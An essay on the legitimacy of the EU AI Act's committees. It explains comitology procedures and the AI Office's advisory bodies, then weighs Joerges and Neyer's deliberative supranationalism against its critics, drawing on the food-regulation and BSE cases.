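# Deliberative supranationalism and the legitimacy of the EU AI Act's committees

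## How EU expert committees work and which ones the AI Act creates

Comitology is the system of committees through which EU member states control how the European Commission, the EU's executive, applies EU law. National government officials sit on each committee and vote on the Commission's draft measures for putting an existing law into practice. The EU's AI Act relies on this system. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers meet, adopted the Act in 2024 to regulate AI systems and general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the models that power chatbots. National authorities and the Commission share the work of enforcing the Act. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls this arrangement hybrid.

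The AI Act has 113 articles but leaves many details open, such as exactly how the Commission should evaluate a powerful model. This raises a question of legitimacy: which officials may fill in these details, and why should people who did not choose them accept the result? A decision is legitimate in this sense if the people under it have good reason to accept it as binding, even if they dislike its content. Elections provide one such reason, but committees of civil servants and experts need another. In 1997, Christian Joerges and Jürgen Neyer proposed one, which they called deliberative supranationalism. They argued that such committees can govern legitimately because they make states justify their positions to one another. Whether this argument helps the AI Act depends partly on which of its bodies make decisions, and most do not.

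### Implementing acts and delegated acts

The Commission can adopt two kinds of measures under an EU law. An implementing act, under Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, sets uniform conditions for applying the law without changing its text. A delegated act, under Article 290, amends or supplements non-essential parts of the law.

Applying EU law is normally the member states' job, so when the Commission does it for them, they keep control, usually through a comitology committee. Parliament and the Council are responsible for changing the law, so they keep a veto when the Commission does so by delegated act. The current terms of that veto for the AI Act are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which amended the Act from 27 July 2026. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a delegated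 act, and either can extend the period by another three months. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts. National experts advise the Commission on drafts but have no vote.

Parliament has much less power over implementing acts. It can tell the Commission that a draft goes beyond the powers the law gives it. The Commission must then review the draft, but may keep it unchanged.

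### The examination procedure, step by step

*Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* sets the rules for committees. Under its advisory procedure, the Commission must consider the committee's opinion but can act against it. The regulation also provides for a stricter examination procedure (Article 5), which the AI Act uses.

A Commission official chairs the committee and has no vote. The chair sends the members a draft, normally at least 14 days before they meet. Until the committee delivers an opinion, any member may suggest amendments and the chair may present a revised text. The chair must try to find solutions with "the widest possible support" and tell the committee how its suggestions were taken into account, especially those many members supported. In justified cases, the chair can ask for votes in writing. A state that does not reply then counts as agreeing, though any member can normally stop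 the written vote and force a meeting.

The committee votes by the same qualified majority as the Council. Under Article 16(4) of the Treaty on European Union, this means at least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27) with at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so three large countries cannot stop a measure on their own. If a qualified majority backs the draft, the opinion is positive and the Commission must adopt the measure. If a qualified majority opposes it, the opinion is negative and the Commission may not adopt it. If neither side reaches a qualified majority, the committee has delivered "no opinion", and the rules are more complicated.

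In a hypothetical case, the Commission drafts common rules on how companies must label AI-generated images. Seventeen states with 58% of the population vote for the draft, six states with 30% vote against, and four states with 12% abstain. Seventeen states are enough, but their share of the population is seven points below the required 65%. The opponents are also far short of a qualified majority, so the committee delivers no opinion.

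The Commission may now adopt the draft anyway, or amend it and try again, unless one of three exceptions applies:

- A simple majority of the committee's members (14 of the 27) opposes the draft. Here only six do, and abstentions do not count as opposition.
- The law under which the Commission is acting rules out adoption without an opinion. The AI Act has no such clause in its committee article, Article 98.
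- The draft concerns one of a few sensitive subjects, among them taxation, financial services and the protection of human health or safety.

The health and safety exception is the hardest to apply to AI. The AI Act exists partly to protect health and safety, so opponents could argue that many of its implementing acts fall under the exception. That argument looks weak for labelling rules but would be much stronger for technical requirements for AI in medical devices.

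When an exception applies, or when the opinion is negative, the chair can either bring an amended draft back to the committee within two months or refer the draft to the appeal committee within one month. In the appeal committee, the member states vote again, usually through more senior representatives, and a Commission official again presides. It normally meets two to six weeks after the referral and uses the same qualified majority. The Commission must adopt the draft if the opinion is positive and cannot adopt it if the opinion is negative. If there is still no opinion, the Commission may adopt the draft, even if it falls under the health and safety exception or a simple majority opposes it.

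This gives the Commission a strong position. Suppose the invented draft did concern health and safety, and all 27 governments repeated their votes on appeal. The Commission could then make the rules binding throughout the EU without winning a qualified majority. If it chose to do so, opponents could stop it only with a qualified majority against the draft.

Outsiders can follow some of this. The Commission must keep a register with the agendas, drafts, summary records and voting results of each committee. The summary records list the national representatives' authorities and organisations, but the regulation does not require the representatives' names. The Commission does not have to put every document online, but the register must give the public a reference to each one, and the EU's general rules on access to documents apply to those not published.

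### What the AI Act committee votes on

Article 98 of the AI Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *CHAPTER XI*, has two short paragraphs. The first creates the Act's committee, and the second applies the examination procedure wherever another article of the Act refers to that paragraph. Article 98 sets no qualifications for members and does not require them to be independent. Governments choose their own representatives, who vote on their behalf.

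The committee therefore has a say only where some other article sends it a matter. These matters include:

- common technical specifications for high-risk AI systems, meaning those under the Act's strictest requirements, where suitable standards are missing (Article 41);
- the rules for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new AI systems under an authority's supervision (Article 58);
- the rules that set up the scientific panel of independent experts (Article 68);
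- the arrangements for evaluating general-purpose models and the procedure for fining their providers, the companies that put them on the market (Articles 92 and 101).

The Commission has held a public consultation on draft rules for evaluations and fines under the AI Act, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

The committee no longer has a role in approving codes of practice, which set out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their obligations under the Act. The original Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act, which required the committee and gave the code general validity within the EU. The Digital Omnibus removed that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", and publishes its assessment. The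 Board is the AI Board, a separate body from the committee. The legislators reasoned that following a code does not give a company a presumption that it complies with the law, so a code has limited legal effect and an implementing act was not strictly necessary.

Under Article 50(7), the committee has also lost its vote on codes for labelling AI-generated content. If the Commission finds such a code inadequate, however, it may write common rules by implementing act, and the committee still votes on those. Article 56(9) contains a similar fallback for general-purpose models.

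The Omnibus narrowed the committee's role in smaller ways too. The Commission's template for monitoring high-risk systems after they reach the market is now guidance, so it no longer requires an implementing act (Article 72(3)). The new Article 75d(3) lets the Commission adopt implementing acts on companies' access to the file in its investigations. It does not refer to Article 98, so as worded it does not require a committee vote.

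The Commission makes some of the most important decisions under the Act through delegated acts rather than through the committee. These decisions determine which companies face the strict rules, and national officials have no vote on them. Under Article 7 the Commission can change the list of uses that count as high-risk. Under Article 51 it can move the threshold above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk, roughly a risk of serious harm on an EU-wide scale. The threshold in the Act is 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training. Since July 2026 the Commission must also specify where the Act's requirements can be relaxed for products if other EU safety law provides equal protection (Article 2(13)).

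### The AI Office and its advisers

In law, the AI Office is the Commission, not a separate agency. Article 3(47), which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Since the Omnibus, it is also solely responsible, with some exceptions, for AI systems built by the company or corporate group that developed the underlying model, and for AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. For those systems, it can inspect premises, order access and impose fines.

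*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) counts three bodies that advise the AI Office and the national authorities. These bodies can vote among themselves, but only a vote of the AI Act committee can block a Commission measure.

| Body | Members | Who chooses them | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act committee | Officials of the member states | National governments | Votes on draft implementing acts |
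| AI Board | One representative per member state | National governments | Advises and coordinates |
| Advisory forum | Industry, civil society and academia | The Commission | Advises |
| Scientific panel | Up to 60 independent experts | The Commission | Advises and issues qualified alerts |

Governments fill both the AI Board and the AI Act committee, so the two are easy to confuse. Under the European Commission's *Article 65*, an online text of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, Board members serve for three years, renewable once, and must have the powers to coordinate their country's authorities. One of them chairs the Board, whereas a Commission official chairs the committee. The AI Office attends the Board without a vote, but it provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda. The Board's job is to "advise and assist" the Commission and the member states, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's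 *Article 66*. The Commission may decide against the Board's opinion even where it must take "utmost account" of it.

Of these bodies, only the advisory forum has seats for companies and campaigners. Article 67 calls for a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial share, between small firms and others. The forum advises the Board and the Commission. Members of the forum and the scientific panel serve two-year terms, according to the European Commission's announcement of their appointments, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

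Members of the scientific panel do not represent a government or an interest group, and they may not seek or take instructions from anyone (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 68*). The European Commission set out the detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). These rules also went through comitology and, according to the preamble, accord with the AI Act committee's opinion. The Commission picks the experts after an open call, for a renewable term of two years. It must appoint between one and three nationals of each EU country, and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, as long as suitable people apply and the panel still covers the necessary fields. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries.

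During their term, experts may not work for or have a contract with an AI provider in a way that could affect their independence. Their declarations of interest are public. The Commission appoints the chair after the panel recommends someone. For each task, the Commission can also appoint a lead expert (the rapporteur) and two contributors.

The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert under Article 90, a formal warning to the AI Office that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Members can start work on an alert on their own initiative, but issuing one takes a majority of the panel, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to either launch measures, such as demanding documents from the provider or evaluating the model, or close the alert. If the Office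 asks for more information, the two weeks start when that information arrives.

If the panel needs a provider's documents for its work, the rapporteur can ask the Office to obtain them, provided a third of the members support the request. The Office weighs the request against the protection of trade secrets and must give reasons if it refuses. But the 2025 rules do not require the Office to give reasons when it closes an alert. Members also receive no fee for alerts they prepare on their own initiative, because the rules provide payment only for tasks the Office requests.

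## Joerges and Neyer's case that committees can govern legitimately

Christian Joerges, a lawyer, and Jürgen Neyer, a political scientist, began their defence of the EU with a fault in its member states. Most other defences respond to the charge that the EU is less democratic than those states. Joerges and Neyer set out their argument in a 1997 European Law Journal article, which drew on their research into how EU committees regulated food.

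### The people a national democracy leaves out

A national parliament answers to its own voters, but its laws also affect people abroad. If one country bans a food additive, a manufacturer in a neighbouring country may lose a large market, and its owners and workers can't vote against the politicians responsible. Joerges and Neyer call this a failure of the nation state. They argue that democracies represent a particular people and have very few mechanisms for taking foreigners into account.

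Joerges and Neyer apply the old democratic slogan "no taxation without representation" to the problem. A state that believes in the slogan must explain what right it has to burden people who had no say. They ask only that each state consider the outsiders it affects and justify what it does to them, not that foreigners vote in national elections or that the EU become a state. On their reading, much of EU law already requires this. The treaty ban on protectionist trade rules, for instance, stops a country from solving its economic problems at its neighbours' expense. They see even the supremacy of EU law over conflicting national law as a way of giving foreigners a hearing.

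In *"Deliberative Supranationalism" Revisited*, Joerges and Neyer (2006) returned to the theory, each writing one half of the paper. In his half, Joerges proposed that people stop complaining about the EU's democratic deficit and look at the democratic failures of the nation state.

This argument justifies EU rules that restrain states, but it gives much weaker support to a committee that writes new rules for the whole EU. Joerges (2001) himself distinguished the two in *'Deliberative Supranationalism'* and admitted that the democratic deficit is most striking in the second. The committees therefore need a separate justification.

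### Why a committee and not a single authority

That justification starts from the fact that the committees' decisions involve values as well as science. Toxicologists can estimate how much harm an additive does at a given dose. But deciding how much harm people should accept in return for cheaper or longer-lasting food also requires value judgments, and a toxicologist's are worth no more than anyone else's. Joerges and Neyer pointed out that no constitutional state had left such decisions entirely to experts.

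These decisions are harder at European level because countries differ in their food traditions and in the risks their people will accept, so a single body is unlikely to find one answer acceptable everywhere. The costs also fall unevenly. Strict safety standards tend to favour countries with technically advanced industries, whose firms can then sell more easily in other countries' markets.

A committee of national officials brings these differences into the decision. Each official has to defend a national position to colleagues whose countries would bear some of the burden. Joerges and Neyer expect this to encourage deliberation, in which participants settle a question by exchanging reasons that could change their minds. The alternative is bargaining, in which participants with fixed interests trade concessions.

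Why would officials with national interests to protect deliberate at all? In his half of the 2006 paper, Neyer reports an answer from the political theorist Jon Elster. People who do not want to look selfish have to present their interests as arguments about the common good, and this limits what they can ask for. Suppose a government wants to keep out a foreign sweetener to protect its sugar-beet farmers, and says that the sweetener is unhealthy. Its argument faces three constraints:

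- It must not match the government's own interest too perfectly, or the other states will see through it.
- It must stay consistent. If a domestic sweetener carries the same risk, the government has to accept limits on that one too.
- It must be plausible, so the government cannot rely on claims that others can easily disprove.

The government may end up supporting a safety limit for both products instead of a ban on one. That result is fairer to the foreign producer, even though the government is no less selfish than before. The theory therefore does not depend on officials having good motives. Joerges and Neyer wrote in 1997 that, with the right structures in place, "the motives of decision-makers become irrelevant".

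Neyer adds a practical reason for deliberation. The EU has no power of its own to force states to obey, and negotiations easily break down when every government insists on its own preferences. Deliberation makes compromise easier by removing the options that nobody can defend as serving the general interest, even though it does not always produce a single right answer.

### The alternative: Majone's independent agencies

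Joerges and Neyer argued against the political scientist Giandomenico Majone, who wanted independent agencies to do much of this work. *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (Majone, 1998) describes the EU as an almost pure "regulatory state". Its budget is too small for large spending programmes, so it governs mainly by making rules. Majone favoured delegating this rule-making to what he called non-majoritarian institutions, which carry out public tasks without answering directly to voters or elected politicians.

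Majone's main reason for delegating to independent bodies was credibility. Politicians face regular elections and cannot bind their successors, so investors and other governments have reason to doubt their promises. A government might promise an electricity company fair prices and then force prices down once the company has built its power stations. Companies that expect this will invest too little. Governments that agree to fine polluters are similarly tempted to go easy on their own firms. An independent body can keep such promises more reliably. Majone accepted that delegation raises a problem of legitimacy, but wanted to solve it by making regulators more accountable, not less independent. Majone (2000) went on to propose giving European agencies wider powers within networks of national regulators.

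Joerges and Neyer agreed with Majone that EU product regulation should stay clear of industrial policy, meaning the promotion of particular national industries. But Majone treated regulation as the efficient correction of market failures, and they did not believe that efficiency could settle how much risk people should bear. Joerges also observed that the agencies the EU had created mostly gathered information for policymakers, and that none had the independence or regulatory power Majone wanted.

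Majone worried that governments would break their promises, whereas Joerges and Neyer worried that governments would ignore their neighbours. A committee of government officials does little to solve Majone's problem, because the officials work for the governments that might break their promises. An agency could help with Joerges and Neyer's problem if national regulators had a real part in its work, as Majone's later proposal suggests. Committees and agencies are therefore less sharply opposed than they seem, and the choice between them depends a good deal on who takes part and what they must justify.

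### What the food study found

Joerges and Neyer studied food partly because the EU had completed most of its food legislation early, so the committees were mainly applying existing law. By the time of the 1997 article, they had conducted 45 expert interviews, sent out about 100 questionnaires and studied hundreds of documents. They described the results as preliminary.

Three committees divided the work. The Standing Committee on Foodstuffs, set up in 1969, was the comitology committee. It consisted of national officials, who voted on the Commission's drafts, and about 35 EU laws referred to it. The Scientific Committee for Food, set up in 1974, consisted of scientists who were supposed to represent their disciplines rather than their countries. The Advisory Committee on Foodstuffs, set up in 1975, represented economic and social interests. The Commission consulted it only on new legislation,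 so companies and consumers had no formal place in implementation, the stage the researchers were studying.

Several findings supported the theory. The Commission usually looked for consensus, although the voting rules did little to constrain it. It raised foreseeable problems early, while people could still discuss them openly, and postponed decisions when states had serious objections. The same delegates often met for years, both in the committee and in the Council groups that negotiated the underlying laws. Over time they came to define problems in similar ways and to understand each other's difficulties in applying the rules. Their governments sometimes had no settled position and left them to use their own judgment. Some delegates influenced what their government wanted, or bypassed it. German civil servants used the nickname "Committee of Permanent Traitors" for the Committee of Permanent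 Representatives, where the member states' ambassadors to the EU meet.

The article also includes a table of questionnaire answers from 14 delegates representing 11 countries, which fits this picture only in part. Two of the delegates had served since the 1970s, but at least half had joined in 1993 or later, so years of acquaintance cannot explain all of the cooperation. Delegates from about half the countries called economic considerations secondary. Several others indicated that these considerations played a part but were not made explicit, as one would expect if officials were presenting national interests as arguments about safety.

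Joerges and Neyer also reported findings that counted against the theory. The Commission controlled the agenda and chaired the meetings. It sometimes gave delegations only a few weeks to work out a position, too little time to consult every interested party at home. It could encourage package deals, a form of bargaining, by putting several topics on one agenda. It also called votes when delegations could not reach consensus and time was short. All but one of the delegates who answered complained that the Commission pushed too hard for results or stretched its powers, though most rated their own influence on the agenda as adequate.

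The Commission also decided when to ask for scientific advice, and it opposed letting the Scientific Committee give opinions without being asked. Scientific evidence was the most effective kind of argument in the Standing Committee, so controlling its supply gave the Commission an advantage over everyone else.

The need for evidence also shifted power between states. Countries with large food industries could get studies and data from their companies, while those without such resources had trouble making their positions sound reasonable, however much they had at stake. Joerges and Neyer wrote of the "silencing" of relatively powerless states, and thought that both this silence and good argument helped explain the committee's high standards of consumer protection. They answered that a state without a settled position may do well to rely on the findings of better-equipped neighbours. That is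 reasonable for a state with little at stake, but it does not help one that has a real interest and too few experts to defend it.

The study shows that officials looked for agreement and argued in scientific terms, but it does not show that arguments rather than interests decided the outcome. Joerges and Neyer thought nobody could measure this. In 1997 they called it premature to present the committees as an attractive new model of government, and Joerges later noted that the study had dealt mostly with uncontroversial issues. Neyer (2005), in *Die Krise der EU und die Stärke einer deliberativen Integrationstheorie*, conceded that very few EU decisions follow deliberative and inclusive procedures. The theory works better as a standard for judging committees than as a description of how they usually behave.

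### How law can make committees give reasons

Since nobody can check officials' motives, Joerges and Neyer relied on law to make officials justify their decisions. They found the beginnings of this in the case law of the European Court of Justice. The Court already required a state restricting imports on health grounds to support its claim with relevant scientific research rather than general conjecture.

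The Court placed similar demands on the EU's own institutions. In *Angelopharm GmbH v Freie Hansestadt Hamburg* (1994), a Hamburg court asked the European Court of Justice whether the EU had validly banned a substance from cosmetics. The judges held that the scientific committee for cosmetics had to be consulted, because neither the Commission nor the committee of national officials could carry out the necessary assessment without scientific help. Joerges and Neyer concluded that experts "must not take over; but they must be heard!" In the food sector, however, they found that the Commission still felt free to choose when to consult scientists, which they considered contrary to the judgment. A state that objected had to bring a slow and expensive court case.

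In an earlier ruling, the Court decided a dispute between a Munich customs office and the Technische Universität München. It held in 1991 that EU institutions making complex technical assessments must examine all relevant aspects carefully and impartially, let the people concerned make their views known, and give adequate reasons for the decision. The duty to give reasons built on a general one in the treaty, then in Article 190. The reasons must be clear enough for people to defend their rights and for judges to review the decision.

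Joerges and Neyer claimed only that the Court's rulings were compatible with their theory, not that the Court had adopted it. The theory also goes further than the rulings, because the duty to give reasons applies to the institution that adopts a measure and does not oblige one national delegate to answer another inside a committee.

Joerges listed several other legal mechanisms that come closer to that. Under a 1983 directive, a government had to notify the Commission of planned national technical rules and put them on hold if there were objections at European level. Safeguard clauses in EU laws let a state object to a rule already in force, which could lead to its amendment. States could also get permission to depart from a common standard. In each case, a government that wanted to act differently had to explain its reasons to the others.

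### Cassis de Dijon and the conflict of laws

In 2006 Joerges restated the theory in terms of conflict of laws, the branch of law that traditionally decides which country's rules apply when a case involves more than one country. He argued that EU law is a new kind of conflict of laws that leaves national legal systems in place and supplies principles for settling clashes between them.

His main example is the Court's 1979 *Cassis de Dijon* judgment. Germany had banned the sale of a French liqueur because it contained less alcohol than comparable German drinks. The Court accepted that a country may restrict trade when necessary to protect, for example, public health or consumers. But a label stating the alcohol content would be enough to keep German buyers from being misled, so Germany could not justify the ban.

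According to Joerges, the Court found a higher rule that both countries could accept because both had committed themselves to free trade, rather than simply preferring French law to German law. The rule was that a restriction on trade must rest on a credible regulatory concern. Germany could still protect its consumers, but not in a way that needlessly shut out French producers, who had no vote in Germany. The legal scholar Damian Chalmers pointed out that the dispute was really between German parties, who were using EU law to pursue their own interests. Joerges accepted the point and called the objection fundamental, but replied that his approach still holds as long as the Court leaves states free to decide which regulatory concerns they consider legitimate.

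A court settles such conflicts one at a time, and some of them have no ready-made rule. For example, EU competition law may allow a contract between two businesses because it helps competition, while the same contract is unfair under national contract law. The EU has power over competition but not over the fairness of such contracts, so neither level can deal with the whole problem. Joerges calls this a "diagonal" conflict and thinks those involved have to work out a solution together. Product safety needs similar cooperation all the time, with expert help, as products and knowledge change. Comitology provides a place for this, where national officials share their concerns and look for a rule they can all accept.

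The comparison with *Cassis* shows what a good committee should do, but the judges in that case were independent of France and Germany and published their reasoning. Committee members work for the governments whose claims they are supposed to assess, so the committee depends much more on rules that make its members answer to one another and to outsiders.

### Conditions for a legitimate committee

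Joerges and Neyer never reduced their theory to a checklist, but their texts contain the material for one. The 1997 article supplies five conditions:

- All the societies that a decision affects can put their views to the committee.
- The members and the Commission try to find a common solution, and support their positions with reasons that the others could accept.
- Independent scientists advise the committee but do not make the decision.
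- The law requires fair and transparent procedures and stated reasons, and courts can enforce these requirements.
- The rules limit the bargaining power of individual states and help knowledge reach all of them.

The later texts add two more:

- States keep a way out when an essential and legitimate concern is at stake, such as the safeguard clauses and exemptions that Joerges described.
- The people affected have a fair say in the decision and a real chance to block it, and the discussion is public. In his half of the 2006 paper, Neyer wrote that deliberation without participation comes close to technocracy, or rule by experts whose decisions those affected can neither shape nor contest. He acknowledged that officials may find it easier to change their minds in private, but considered the price of secrecy unacceptable.

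## The case that committee government is technocracy or state bargaining

Critics of Joerges and Neyer make two complaints. Some lawyers and democratic theorists accept that officials in committees reason with one another, but object that nobody else has a say. Some political scientists doubt that the officials do so at all when a lot of money is at stake. These complaints are in tension, because an official who stubbornly defends a national interest deliberates poorly but does at least represent someone. A good answer to one complaint can therefore strengthen the other.

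### Weiler's infranationalism

The legal scholar Joseph Weiler attacked the theory in the epilogue to a 1999 book on EU committees that Joerges co-edited. Weiler had argued since 1981 that the EU rested on a balance: its law bound the member states tightly, but national governments kept political control by negotiating that law. Committees fit neither half of this balance, because an official who helps to settle a safety limit is not negotiating as a minister would or applying the law as a judge would. Weiler called their work infranationalism, government by mid-level officials and experts that operates "below the public macro and the individual micro".

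Weiler compared comitology to a newly discovered subatomic particle that forces physicists to revise everything else. He meant that committees affect every stage of EU decision-making, so lawyers could not treat them as a technical afterthought. He also called the term "deliberative supranationalism" a "semantic faux pas".

Joerges replied that infranationalism is a reality and that legal disapproval cannot abolish it. Administrations inside democratic states also mix law and politics, and he saw no reason to stop trying to bring the European version under legal rules. In 2006 he added that comitology has more legal structure than Weiler's term "infranationalism" suggests. He also cited research showing that delegates tend to arrive with well-prepared positions that have legitimacy at home.

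Evidence from national ministries weakens that last point. For *Accounting for input in comitology committees*, Brandsma surveyed and interviewed the Dutch and Danish superiors of committee members. The superiors could generally reward or punish their subordinates, but they did not actively process information about the committees and seldom discussed what their subordinates contributed to them. Brandsma concluded that accountability is lost somewhere between the European and national levels.

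The theory also contains a tension over how much freedom delegates should have. In 1997 Joerges and Neyer welcomed the finding that some delegates had no firm instructions and could use their own judgment, but this freedom weakens delegates' link to voters at home. Strict instructions would strengthen that link but leave delegates little room to change position. Neyer wrote in 2006 that governments expect their representatives to question other countries' interests but not their own, so one could call deliberation among representatives a contradiction in terms. Governments can ease the problem by setting the aim and letting delegates choose the means, but this only works if someone at home checks how delegates used that freedom.

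### Good reasoning without self-government

The political theorist Rainer Schmalz-Bruns made the most serious democratic objection. He argued that Joerges and Neyer had cut democracy's tie to the public and replaced self-government with paternalistic rule over the people. Even if officials weighed every argument fairly, the citizens affected would have taken no part. Oliver Gerstenberg and Charles Sabel agreed that the theory had become technocratic. They favoured what they called directly-deliberative polyarchy, in which the people who face a problem work on it themselves and learn from how others have dealt with it.

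The Norwegian political scientists Erik Oddvar Eriksen and John Erik Fossum distinguish a general public, meaning open debate in civil society, from "strong publics", meaning institutions that both deliberate and decide. In the general public, people discover problems and dramatise them until decision-makers have to respond. Eriksen and Fossum argue that a strong public is necessary for democracy but not sufficient. A committee that reasons well but hears little from the general public may never learn that people object to something its members take for granted.

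Joerges called Schmalz-Bruns's objection the most important one and wrote that he would not even try to refute it. He offered three considerations instead:

- Being a citizen does not qualify anyone to judge a technical risk, and nobody has explained how everyone affected by such decisions could really take part in them. National democracies have the same difficulty.
- Lay people cannot overrule an expert on matters of fact, but they can insist on hearing other experts. Drawing on the sociologist Klaus Eder, Joerges argued that European regulation tends to produce counter-experts, that the two sides watch each other, and that the people affected watch both.
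- Committees are open to view for those who look. By 2001 anyone could write to a Commission e-mail address for daily news of their work and, he warned, "will be over-informed".

These points describe what a determined campaigner or trade association can do. Joerges conceded that the committees' link to the wider public depends on how much attention an issue attracts and on whether those concerned insist on a debate. He called this the most important flaw of comitology as it stood, and admitted that his defence had been evasive about democracy.

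Neyer (2000), in *The Regulation of Risks and the Power of the People*, used the crisis over BSE, or "mad cow disease", to argue that public concern can come to dominate administrative logic. But vets identified the disease in 1986, and the public alarm came only in 1996, after the British government disclosed a possible link to a fatal human illness. By the time outsiders knew enough to put pressure on the committees, it was late to start contesting their decisions.

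Fischer (2008), in *European governance still technocratic?*, described the EU's old scientific committees for food as textbook examples of technocracy. Formally they only advised, but the Commission usually followed them, and its president Jacques Santer said in 1997 that it had never ignored a scientific recommendation. Fischer found that the reforms after the BSE crisis moved the system away from this model, towards having politicians decide after independent advice and towards more dialogue with the public. By June 2008 the EU's environment ministers were calling the European food agency's risk assessments of genetically modified organisms insufficient, and the German minister, Sigmar Gabriel, asked whether approval was essentially a scientific or a political question. The experts' view was not final in that dispute, although the challenge came from ministers rather than citizens.

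By 2006 Joerges and Neyer had narrowed their claim. Joerges wrote that they had never presented committees as the arrival of deliberative democracy in the EU, or defended comitology as it was. He accepted some blame for the misunderstanding, because by calling to "constitutionalise" comitology they had implied that a few laws or wise judgments could turn it into a transnational democracy. He also conceded that they might have been too enthusiastic. The philosopher Andreas Føllesdal objected that "deliberation" was the wrong word for what they had observed, and Joerges answered only that it was hard to find a better one.

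Neyer's half of the paper offers the critics more support. He used participation to distinguish democratic from technocratic deliberation, and added that a right to take part is worth little if people may only contribute expertise or support an agenda they cannot challenge. Without participation, he wrote, one can at best hope for deliberation for the people, not by them. The food committees he and Joerges had studied would fail this test because consumers and companies had no formal place in them at the implementation stage, though Neyer did not present his argument as a criticism of the 1997 article.

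### Committees as a way to control the Commission

In the early 1960s the Council let the Commission adopt detailed rules but, in sensitive areas, made it consult committees of national officials first. The political scientist Mark Pollack explains this with principal–agent theory, which economists developed for cases where one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) whose aims may differ. In his account, the member states are the principals and the Commission is their agent. The member states delegate because they need a credible and independent regulator, and they set up committees to check that it does not pursue its own agenda. On this view, national officials come to meetings to protect their governments' interests, so we should expect them to bargain.

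The behaviour of the EU institutions fits this account. When legislators negotiate a new law, the Council tends to ask for strict committee procedures, while the Commission and Parliament prefer soft ones or none. But Brandsma and Blom-Hansen (2007) point out in *The EU Comitology System* that this evidence is indirect. It shows that governments think the Commission needs watching, and they could be wrong.

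Joerges agrees that governments wanted control. In his 2006 account, the states accepted the committees because they hoped to supervise the Commission, and the Commission accepted them because it needed national administrators' help. He thinks the committees developed into a forum for solving problems together, although nobody had planned one. That is possible, since people often use an institution for something its founders did not intend. So the dispute is about how the committees work in practice.

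### The BSE crisis

In *The Perils of Committee Governance*, Krapohl and Zurek (2006) tested the two accounts on BSE. They worked out what each government stood to gain or lose, and compared this with the rules the EU adopted in three periods. They didn't study the committee meetings themselves because the meetings could no longer be observed, and officials interviewed years later might describe what they wished had happened.

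From 1986 to 1996, BSE was mainly a British problem. Britain had a strong incentive to play down the risk, because the other states would probably ban its beef if they thought it dangerous. British ministers relied on a report by an expert group, the Southwood Working Party, which thought BSE would probably not pass from cattle to other species. This was an educated guess, and researchers had already shown that the disease could infect mice. British experts also chaired and dominated the EU's scientific working group on BSE. When German officials refused to follow the common line, the head of the Commission's agriculture department rebuked the German health minister. Between 1990 and 1994, the EU adopted almost no new measures against the disease, and the Council never debated it.

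The second period began in March 1996, when the British government announced the possible link to human illness. Within a week the EU banned British beef. The ban let the other states both protect their consumers and help their own farmers, and they had little wish to accept costly rules at home. The Commission's scientific advisers recommended removing the riskiest cattle tissues from the food chain throughout the EU. The proposal did not win a qualified majority in the committee of national officials, and the Council rejected it. A later version passed, but the states kept postponing it, and it never took effect.

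In 2000, new tests found BSE in herds that governments had considered safe, including in Germany. The Commission soon got its rules on risky tissues adopted, along with a temporary ban on feeding meat and bone meal to any farm animal. Krapohl and Zurek conclude that states cooperated only once most of them had BSE and stood to gain from common rules.

The timing is strong evidence that interests mattered, particularly because the scientific case for removing risky tissues was available years before the states accepted it. But it does not prove that the states were bargaining, because the tests of 2000 changed what governments knew as well as what they stood to lose. An official who sincerely believed that BSE was a British problem would have changed position at the same time.

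The BSE case is awkward for deliberative supranationalism even if every official was sincere. Neyer argues that selfish governments deliberate because they have to be plausible and consistent. But while the science was uncertain, Britain could make a plausible argument that suited its beef industry. The need for consistency didn't restrain it much either, since Britain banned meat and bone meal from cattle feed at home in 1988 but let companies export the meal to other member states until 1990.

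Joerges answers that the veterinary committees belonged to agricultural policy, where experts and policymakers were too close, whereas the food committees he had studied were more independent. This is a fair reply about scientific advice, but it does not address unequal costs, which can arise in any field. Krapohl and Zurek accept that committees may solve problems together when costs are spread more evenly. When costs are uneven, they see a need for an independent regulator or for precise legal rules that courts can enforce. The political scientist Thomas Gehring looked to the division of labour for a remedy. If one body sets general criteria and another applies them to single cases, the second has less to bargain over.

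Krapohl (2003) had already noted, in an article on the last phase of the crisis, that the two theories focus on different committees. The disagreement may therefore arise partly from generalising from a few committees to all of them.

### What delegates say and what the statistics count

Brandsma and Blom-Hansen surveyed the Danish and Dutch representatives on nearly all the comitology committees active in 2006, and 294 of the 358 officials (82%) replied. In their 2009 article, Blom-Hansen and Brandsma report that some committees work mostly by expert argument and others mostly by bargaining, depending on the issues they handle. Bargaining is more common where decisions create winners and losers among the states, which agrees with the BSE study.

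The 2007 paper used the survey to examine the Commission's conduct. Delegates saw it mediating more in committees where decisions affected the states unequally, and less where the subject was highly technical. It promoted its own policies less where politicians took a strong interest in the committee's work. It also promoted them less under the strictest procedure then in use than under a milder one, as Pollack would expect. But this last difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for which Commission department ran the committee, so they treated it only as a hint.

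The high response rate strengthens the survey's findings, but it covers only two small, wealthy countries out of the 25 in the EU at the time. It also relies on delegates' own accounts of their meetings. Officials who like to think of themselves as reasonable may report more argument and less bargaining than a neutral observer would, so their reports of bargaining are probably more reliable than their reports of argument.

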